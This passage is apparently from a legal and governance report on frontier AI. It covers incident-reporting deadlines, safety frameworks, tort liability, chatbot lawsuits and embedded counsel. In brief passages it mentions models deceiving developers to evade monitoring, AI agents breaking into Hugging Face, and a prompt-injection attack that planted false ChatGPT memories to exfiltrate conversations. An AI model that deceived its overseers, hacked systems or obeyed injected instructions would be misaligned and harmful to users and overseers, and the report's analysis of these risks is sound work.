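The American definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so a company could suffer a serious breach without having to report it to the state. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no publicly reported injury, so under California's law it would probably have been reportable only if OpenAI's agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

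The Code is stricter on this point. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. They have two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

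California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier in an investigation, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The person who receives the first alert should record when it arrived, in case the timing is later disputed.

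### Duties that reach internal use

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report while only its own employees use a model, even if that lasts for months. The state laws cover internal use in other ways. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including a model getting round oversight, and must describe how the company reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. California's law also requires the developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

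The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. It might still have broken its own framework, but the state would have to find that out. The summaries are also confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot easily notice that one is missing.

In the EU, most duties depend on the developer placing a model on the market, although under the Code, signatories should assess risks throughout a model's life. METR's draft applies to models that a company develops, releases or only uses. Once a model can do machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, METR would want a governance board and an outside organisation to approve a safety case before employees use the model. No law yet requires this approval.

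### When a safety framework becomes a promise

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that one set of evaluations had been three days late, it faced no specific penalty. Under California's law, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt.

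Because breaking its own framework can cost a company money, its lawyers have a reason to take out the numbers. If a safety team writes "We repeat biological-risk tests after every fourfold increase in training compute", the attorney general could use the company's records to prove a breach. If a lawyer changes this to "We repeat tests at appropriate intervals", almost any schedule will comply. The change protects the company but makes the framework much less useful to everyone else. The law provides a defence for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't cover breaches of the framework, so a company that breaks a precise promise by honest mistake can still be penalised.

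New York's law discourages vagueness by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase the Californian and Illinois laws leave out. How much difference this makes will depend on how demanding the regulator and the courts are. New York's regulator can also make rules requiring more information. The Illinois auditor is a weaker check on vagueness, since an auditor may have to report that a company complied even if its promise was empty. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

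A company can also change the commitments in its framework. California and New York require it to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, but neither state forbids weakening the framework. The wording of the laws might allow a company to revise its framework, release a model under the new terms the next day and publish the revision several weeks later. A court might reject that reading, but a legal team could avoid the argument by publishing the revision before the release.

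OpenAI splits its commitments between a governance framework and a Preparedness Framework, which may also reduce its legal exposure. If only the governance framework counts as the legally required document, breaking the Preparedness Framework may not bring the same penalty. But California forbids materially misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk wherever they appear, so lawyers should check the launch announcement as carefully as the system card.

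Employees will often be the only people who know that a company has broken its framework. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks and report a violation. Large developers in those states must let these staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. New York's Act has no such provisions. In all three states, only the authorities can seek penalties for breaking a framework, but a person harmed by a model may still sue under ordinary liability law.

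### Government testing before release

Government scientists test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK's AI Security Institute works in a similar way, and no British statute requires a developer to hand over a model. In late 2024, the two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

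Hatheway objects that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that CAISI presents itself as industry's main contact in government rather than as an independent evaluator. These objections are fair, but voluntary testing can still find a flaw that the company missed, and a developer that released a model after an official warning would struggle to claim ignorance later. The larger problem is that a developer that dislikes the results can give the institute less time with the next model.

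The White House came close to adopting a broader scheme in May 2026. The month before, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too capable at hacking for general release. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft order under which companies could share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The order would also have set up a clearinghouse for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The draft expressly ruled out licensing, advance approval and penalties. But President Trump dropped it on 21 May, hours before the signing, after his former AI adviser David Sacks relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone. Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

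On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. But California's ban on misleading statements might apply if one of these companies falsely claimed to follow the accord and the claim concerned how it manages catastrophic risk.

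Congress could replace much of this state law. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stay on the checklist until Congress or a court sets them aside.

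### A release in January 2027

A hypothetical American developer is privately owned and had revenue of more than $500 million in 2026. It has signed the EU code and already serves customers in New York. On 1 September 2026 it learned that a new model would cross the European computing threshold, and the finished model also exceeds the American threshold. It plans to release the model in the EU, California and New York on Wednesday 20 January 2027.

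| Latest date | What the developer must do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notify the Commission that the model will cross the threshold | EU |
| 13 October 2026 | Confirm the safety framework, then give the AI Office a copy within five business days | EU |
| 1 January 2027 | Have a disclosure statement on file and a detailed safety framework online | New York |
| 20 January | Publish the transparency report, which can be the system card | California, New York |
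| 20 January | Submit the Model Report, publish the training-data summary and have the technical documentation ready | EU |
| 10 February | Submit the full Model Report, if the developer had good reason to send only an interim one at launch | EU |
| 19 February | Publish the revised framework with reasons, if it changed on launch day | California, New York |
| About 31 March | Send summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, unless a different schedule applies | California, New York |
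| 20 July | Check whether the Model Report needs an update, if this is still one of the developer's most capable models | EU |

The developer cannot wait until the launch to file in New York, because it already has customers there and the duty takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. If the model is available in Illinois, as it almost certainly would be, the developer needs a disclosure statement there too.

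Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March the developer discovers that thieves have stolen the model's weights and that someone has been injured as a result. If more people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning. New York's report is due on Thursday 4 March, the EU's on 6 March and California's on 16 March. In practice the lawyers will write one factual account in time for New York and adapt it for the others. They can correct the American reports later, so it is better to file an incomplete report on time than to miss the deadline.

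The table omits several steps that a careful developer might take. No law requires a developer to give the model to CAISI or the British institute, wait for their findings, or build a full safety case. The Code normally calls for testing by outside evaluators, but only signatories have accepted that commitment. Delaying a release is also largely voluntary in the United States. Under California's law, a developer could publish an accurate report of a severe risk and release the model at the same time, provided that its own framework allowed it. That release would be harder to defend in Europe, where a developer that has signed the Code may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable and can explain why to the AI Office.

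## Judging liability for harms nobody foresaw

A developer can file every document on time and still be sued by someone its model has hurt. The court then asks whether the developer should have expected the harm. American rules come mostly from state courts and vary by state. The EU has a common directive on defective products, which each member state must write into its own law.

### What three common claims require

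In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the harm. Nobody can guard against a danger that nobody could know about, so the outcome depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. But a developer cannot defend itself just by showing that it did what its rivals do. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs then had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, conclude from such cases that voluntary standards already have some legal force, since a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice.

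A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the developer's conduct. In California, a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The plaintiff can also win by showing that the design caused the harm, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Both are forms of strict liability, so a careful maker can still lose. Foresight matters mainly for how people use the product, because a maker is responsible for misuse that it could reasonably foresee. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on the ordinary-user test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

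In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker knew of a danger, or could have known of it from the best science of the time, and did not tell users. For example, if a developer's tests show that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, the developer should probably tell users even if it has no fix.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid arguing about foresight by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute, because a court may treat the breach itself as negligence. Four of the early ChatGPT suits take this approach, alleging that OpenAI broke California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The figure of four comes from The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which took it from the plaintiffs' motion and warns that the motion is partisan.

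### The kind of harm and the path to it

A developer rarely escapes liability by showing that nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp to explore the hole, the lamp fell in, and an unforeseeable explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of children playing with paraffin lamps.

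Liability for an unforeseen harm depends heavily on what the parties prove. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and hot metal from welding at a wharf set it alight. The wharf's owner lost its case before the Privy Council in London in 1961, because the court accepted that the ship's operators could not have known that such oil would burn on water. In 1966 the same court heard claims over two ships that had burned in the fire. On different evidence, it decided that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire and should have acted on it, since stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

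A court would face similar choices over AI. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in of July 2026. Its lawyers would say that AI agents with hacking skills had hacked a company, a harm that developers have listed in their frameworks for years. OpenAI's lawyers might stress the unusual route the agents took. A court that followed the Edinburgh case would probably prefer the broader description. A risk that surprised everyone inside a company can still be foreseeable in law, because most AI accidents end in a familiar kind of harm, such as death, theft or damaged computers.

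### The Hand formula and a number nobody knows

A company does not have to take every possible precaution, even against a foreseeable risk. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, the American judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the tugboat case, proposed a rule for how much care is enough. Under his rule, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

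Suppose a developer could delay a release for more tests at a cost of $20 million, and that a disaster would cause losses of $5 billion. The delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of disaster by 0.4 percentage points. Releasing without the delay is negligent if the tests would cut the probability by 1 point, for an expected saving of $50 million, but reasonable if they would cut it by only 0.01 points, for an expected saving of $0.5 million.

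To estimate how much extra tests would reduce the probability of disaster, an expert has to guess how likely the model is to have a disastrous flaw, how likely the tests are to find it, and how likely the company is to fix it. The guesses below are hypothetical, but an honest expert could probably defend any row.

| Disastrous flaw exists | Tests find it | Fix works | Cut in probability | Expected saving | Negligent to skip the delay? |
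|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 50% | 1 point | $50 million | Yes |
| 4% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 point | $20 million | Borderline |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01 point | $0.5 million | No |

Experience will not soon show whether the delay is worthwhile, because at the break-even figure it would prevent one disaster in every 250 releases, and no developer has released anywhere near 250 frontier models. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the disaster would cost $500 billion, the delay would save an expected $50 million even on the guesses in the last row.

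When nobody knows the probability of a harm, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. In a negligence case that is the plaintiff, so jurors who cannot tell whether the delay was justified should find for the developer. But jurors know that the disaster happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of such knowledge in a 1995 experiment about a flood. Three-quarters of the participants who judged in advance thought the flood too unlikely to justify a precaution, while most of those who knew it had happened thought that failing to take the precaution was negligent.

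### The development-risk defence

A maker can also argue that science could not have revealed the danger at the time of sale. American lawyers usually call this a "state of the art" argument, and its effect varies by state. In Europe it is called the development-risk defence. If a developer proves this defence, it owes nothing under product liability law.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, keeps the defence. It covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by factors that include reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release.

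To use the defence, a developer must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on similar wording in the old directive, held that even the most advanced knowledge counts if it was accessible at the time. A court adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European maker could hardly have found. For AI, this probably means that a conference paper describing a weakness counts, but a rival's secret test results do not.

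The defence depends on the state of knowledge at launch "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, so if researchers discover a flaw six months after launch, the developer will probably lose the defence for later injuries. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared only after launch if its own update, or its failure to supply a necessary one, caused the defect.

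Member states can also exclude the defence. They may keep existing rules that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, or adopt new ones for particular types of product if they can show a public interest. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all under the old directive.

Other parts of the Directive help people who cannot inspect a model. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence that it had to disclose. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut either presumption. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not use the Directive to recover its own losses. Individuals can claim for injury (including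 medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or loss of personal data.

### Where the chatbot cases stand

The best-known cases concern chatbots and mental health, and none has produced a reported finding that a chatbot was defective. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and failed to respond when he spoke of harming himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her claims about design and warnings.

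Lawyers describe that ruling differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether the chatbot was a "product" as an open question, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court decided it was one. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* says the judge allowed product claims about features, such as the lack of an age check, but not about the ideas the chatbot expressed. That distinction may explain the disagreement. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four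 others on undisclosed terms.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is ongoing. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had sold a defective product, put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Its answer to the lawsuit, quoted by Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also argues that he had thought about suicide since the age of 11, and that he broke its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice on self-harm. The terms may help OpenAI argue misuse, but they weaken its claim that nobody could foresee such use, because a company does not usually forbid something it has never imagined a user doing.

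The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT cases so that one judge could handle them all. OpenAI supported this, and Adam's father opposed it. The order also put challenges to the pleadings on hold until a judge took over the group. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There is no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or, if it is, whether it is defective. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in the California cases. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

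On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. To win on that charge, a state would mostly have to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, so it should matter less whether a particular injury was foreseeable. The complaints cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. None of these allegations has reached trial.

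The closest thing to a precedent comes from social media. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand, as described in Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. The judge distinguished between harm caused by the apps' design, which the jury could consider, and harm caused by the content on them. This distinction may be harder to draw for a chatbot, because its design largely consists of how it chooses its words.

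### Strict liability, negligence or documented care

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts treat blasting with explosives. The developer would pay for harm that resulted from the danger even if it had been careful and its product had no identifiable defect, so courts would not have to decide whether it had taken reasonable care. The developer would have to make its own estimate for the Hand formula, using information that a jury never sees, and would bear the cost if the estimate was too low. It would also have to consider whether the model was worth building at all, which courts seldom ask in negligence cases.

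The main objection is that no company can pay more than it owns. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with estimated assets of $50 million to $100 million and liabilities in the same range, and hopes to settle all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing and staff. If a company that size caused a $5 billion disaster, the victims would recover very little, and the threat of a judgment larger than it could pay would give its managers no further reason to be careful. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so they or legislators would have to change the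 law first.

Supporters of negligence liability would rather improve the test of reasonable care than drop it. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that negligence directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems rather than to the technology. A developer can also lower its liability by being careful, and does not have to pay for harm from dangers that nobody could have discovered. But the victims of such harm then bear the whole loss. Courts also have few settled practices to compare a developer's conduct with, because the industry is young.

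Kierans and colleagues would fill that gap with documented duties of care, which would require developers to record how they look for risks, what they find and why they accept the risks that remain. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of this kind can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also suggest capping liability for developers who obtain certification from a federal body. American law already caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident at the amount of insurance available, though Kierans and colleagues concede that this cap does not limit the damage itself.

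A company can also keep excellent records and still be unsafe. Kierans and colleagues describe how, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while practising what other researchers called the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They therefore want companies to document real engagement with new risks, but an assessor would struggle to tell real engagement from a well-written form. A company also could not document a risk that nobody had thought of. Of the three approaches, only strict liability would make a developer pay for harm from such a risk.

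### Whether it pays to look for risks

A company's own safety work can become evidence against it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her while using ChatGPT. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, but an employee reopened it the next day. She argues this shows OpenAI knew he was dangerous.

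Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make a similar argument. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account eight months before the shooting, and the company closed the account without telling the police. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that the safety team wanted to alert the police and that the department responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Both groups of plaintiffs can cite flags only because OpenAI monitored its users.

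Avoiding the search for dangers usually does not make a developer safer from liability. In a negligence case, a developer is responsible for what it should have known, and a plaintiff can point to tests that other companies run. A developer's own ignorance does not count under the European defence, and state laws already require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer is in the worst position if it finds a serious danger and releases the model unchanged, because a jury may treat that as conscious disregard for safety and award punitive damages. It is much better protected if it looks for dangers and fixes those it finds.

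The incentive is weaker where no test exists yet. A plaintiff can hardly prove that a reasonable developer would have run a test nobody had invented, and in Europe the defence remains available as long as no existing method could have revealed the defect. A company that pays for research into new tests may therefore create new obligations for itself. This matters most for the risks that are hardest to foresee, since finding them is likely to require new methods. Under Weil's proposal, a developer able to pay would have a stronger reason to do this research, because it would owe the same compensation whether or not it had known of the danger.

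American law addresses a similar problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using a safety improvement that a company made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. No comparable general protection covers a test that revealed a danger before the accident, apart from legal privilege, which protects only some communications with lawyers. A broad protection would be hard to defend because it would also shield a company that found the danger and ignored it. Legislators could limit the protection to developers that acted on the result before release, but the parties would then argue over whether the developer had done enough.

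## Placing lawyers and safety staff in development teams

A lawyer who first sees a product feature a week before launch can usually change its wording but rarely its design, because by then engineers have built other things on top of the design and someone has promised a date. Safety researchers have the same problem. A company can avoid this by having both work within product or research teams from early on, an arrangement called embedded counsel in the case of lawyers. The drawback is that people find it hard to judge work they helped to make.

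### Three ways to organise review

In the simplest arrangement, a team builds a feature and submits it to a central group of reviewers shortly before launch. The reviewers did not build the feature and see launches from the whole company, so they can spot problems that appear only in the finished product, or notice that two teams have promised users opposite things. This arrangement also needs few staff. If a company launches 40 features a year and each takes four working days to review, one person could review them all.

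Objections come late. For example, reviewers might discover that a feature stores medical details in a form that engineers cannot fully delete. If rebuilding the database would delay the launch by two months, the team may offer to add a warning to the settings page instead. The reviewers may accept this because they don't want to be blamed for the delay. They also know only what the team put in its submission.

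Lawyers and safety researchers embedded in development teams hear about a database while it is still being designed, when changing it might take an afternoon. They also learn things that nobody would write in a submission, such as an engineer's private doubts about a test result. But if 30 teams each need a lawyer and a safety researcher, and each specialist can follow three teams, the company needs 20 specialists instead of one reviewer.

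Embedded specialists can also be captured, meaning they come to share the team's aims and judge its work too kindly. This can happen without bad faith, since a lawyer who approved a design in March and objects to it in June has to admit a mistake in front of colleagues. Capture is more likely if the product manager writes the lawyer's performance review, so the legal department should write it instead. Responsibility can also become unclear. Engineers may assume that the lawyer in the room would have raised any problem, while the lawyer assumes that the engineers would have mentioned any important change. A lawyer's casual remark can also turn into "legal cleared it" by the time it reaches an executive, which is one innocent explanation for the exemption Mira Murati testified about.

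A company with embedded specialists can still have someone else do the final check. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with its report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in Anthropic's own safety work, wrote a separate internal review of the report. METR, which reviewed the report from outside the company, received an unredacted draft of the internal review.

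A second reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the reviewer embedded in the development team. If each misses a fifth of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one problem in 25. But a second reviewer who starts from the embedded colleague's summary will tend to overlook whatever the colleague overlooked, and the share that both miss will rise back towards one in five. The second reviewer should therefore read the raw test results and design documents before the colleague's conclusions. This duplicates some work, and somebody needs the authority to settle disagreements just before launch, or each reviewer may treat the other as responsible. The arrangement is excessive for a small product change, such as a new menu, but probably worth the money for a frontier model.

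Under any of these arrangements, reviewers have to keep up with the engineers. Calvin French-Owen, who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the team went from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. A reviewer who joined such a project two weeks before launch would have missed five of the seven weeks. He listed engineers, researchers, designers, marketing staff and a product manager on the team, but no lawyer or safety specialist. He may have left out people from other departments, and he also wrote that OpenAI had more people working on safety than outsiders might guess.

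### Memory in a chatbot

In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT, which lets the chatbot use facts from one conversation in another. In April 2025 it extended the feature to draw on all of a user's past chats. Suppose a rival developer plans to build something similar in 12 weeks, with a lawyer and a safety researcher on the team.

In week one, the lawyer asks what the chatbot will store and about whom. EU data protection law treats facts about health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories, which a company may process only with explicit consent or on one of a few other grounds. The lawyer might therefore propose that the chatbot save such facts only when the user asks it to, and that memory be off by default in Europe. The lawyer would also want each memory to be a separate record, linked to the conversation it came from, so that the company can honour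 deletion requests. Engineers cannot easily remove one fact from a summary that blends 200 conversations.

The safety researcher asks who can write to the memory. If the chatbot saves facts while reading a web page, an attacker can hide instructions in the page. In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT through untrusted content, then used a planted memory to make the Mac app send a user's conversations to his server. The safety researcher might let only the user's own messages create memories. They would also ask for tests that simulate weeks of conversation, because a chatbot that remembers a user's delusion may keep returning to it. Adam Raine's parents name memory among the features they blame for his death.

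By the final week before release, neither the lawyer nor the safety specialist can change much about the product. The lawyer compares the launch announcement and privacy notice with the finished product. If there is a delete button, the lawyer checks whether it also removes backups, and how soon. A court order can change the answer even if the product stays the same. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. At this stage, the lawyer can still correct the notice, or hold a feature back in one country or from teenagers.

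The researcher spends the final week attacking the finished version and checking that earlier fixes work. If memories from web pages are still getting through, the researcher can recommend launching to 1% of users, or switching off memory whenever the chatbot is reading a page. Switching off memory is possible only if the engineers built a way to do it, which the researcher should have asked for in week one.

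### Whom the lawyer works for

Under American rules of professional conduct, which each state adopts in its own version, an embedded lawyer represents the company rather than its managers or engineers, even if the lawyer works with one team every day. If an engineer tells the lawyer about skipping a safety test, the company can decide to disclose the conversation, even to the authorities, though the engineer may think it will stay between the two of them. The lawyer is supposed to explain this when the engineer's interests and the company's diverge.

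The lawyer's duty to the company can also require reporting a problem to someone above the manager responsible. Under the American Bar Association's model rule 1.13, a lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law, or breaking a legal duty to the company, in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must act in the company's best interest. That normally means telling a higher authority and, if the matter is serious enough, the board. The rule does not apply to a release that is dangerous but lawful. However, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can now break California law as well, so a lawyer may have to tell a higher authority about a missed test that used to concern only the safety team.

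Lawyers find it much harder to raise concerns outside the company. The model rules allow a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but California allows it only to prevent a criminal act likely to cause such harm. A California lawyer who thinks a lawful launch will cause deaths can warn the board or resign, but probably cannot tell a journalist. Safety researchers have no comparable professional duty of secrecy, although their employment contracts may restrict what they disclose.

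Since 2003, federal rules have also required a listed company's lawyers, if they practise before the Securities and Exchange Commission, to report evidence of a material violation, such as securities fraud, to the company's chief legal officer. If they get no adequate response, they must normally take the evidence to the board or one of its committees. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so a misleading claim about its safety work could now mislead shareholders too.

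Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain communications with a lawyer from an opponent in court. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that the privilege can cover a company lawyer's conversations with ordinary employees, but that it protects the communications and not the underlying facts. If a model does alarmingly well on a test of bioweapons knowledge, the company cannot make that result privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

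Embedded counsel have a weaker claim to privilege than outside lawyers because they give so much ordinary business advice. Federal courts in California ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, and a lawyer's comment on a launch schedule may well fail that test. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2010 that messages to and from in-house lawyers get no protection in the European Commission's competition investigations. The Commission also enforces the AI Act against frontier developers, so these messages may not be protected in AI Act investigations either.

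### How lawyers changed breach reports

Some of the most detailed evidence on how legal privilege affects technical records comes from cybersecurity. When hackers break into a company, it often calls a lawyer first. The lawyer then hires the forensic investigators, hoping a court will treat their findings as part of legal advice or as preparation for a lawsuit. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied the effects through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, because recording would have made people uncomfortable, and later sent all the participants a summary of the findings to correct.

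None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When there was a report, lawyers edited it closely, and one gave the instruction "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several tried to keep security recommendations out of writing altogether. They worried that if a client received nine recommendations, followed three and was then hacked through a weakness covered by one of the other six, the report would help prove negligence.

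Many lawyers instead passed on the advice orally, and some thought that was enough. Investigators replied that lawyers often got technical details wrong, and that IT managers lost a document they could have used to request funding. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so companies tend to have the poorest records of their worst failures, the ones they most need to learn from.

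Lawyers often blamed a 2020 court decision involving the bank Capital One, which made them less confident that they could keep such reports secret. One said that about 75% of his cases produced written reports before the decision, and at least 75% produced none afterwards.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved law firms and interviewed no in-house general counsel. An embedded lawyer will still be working with the same engineers next year, and so may be less willing to leave them without a written record than an outside firm that handles thousands of breaches a year.

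Release review is more like the security assessments that companies commission before any breach, and participants' answers about those were more mixed. Several lawyers said they toned down assessments that made a client look bad, and one asked a security firm to leave a terrible report in draft. But most participants doubted that companies skip assessments for fear of lawsuits, because the benefits of better security far outweigh the legal risk. If the same holds for AI, lawyers will affect how a developer's staff describe test results more than whether the developer tests a model.

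### General Motors' lawyers and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The board commissioned a report from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, whose team interviewed more than 230 people.

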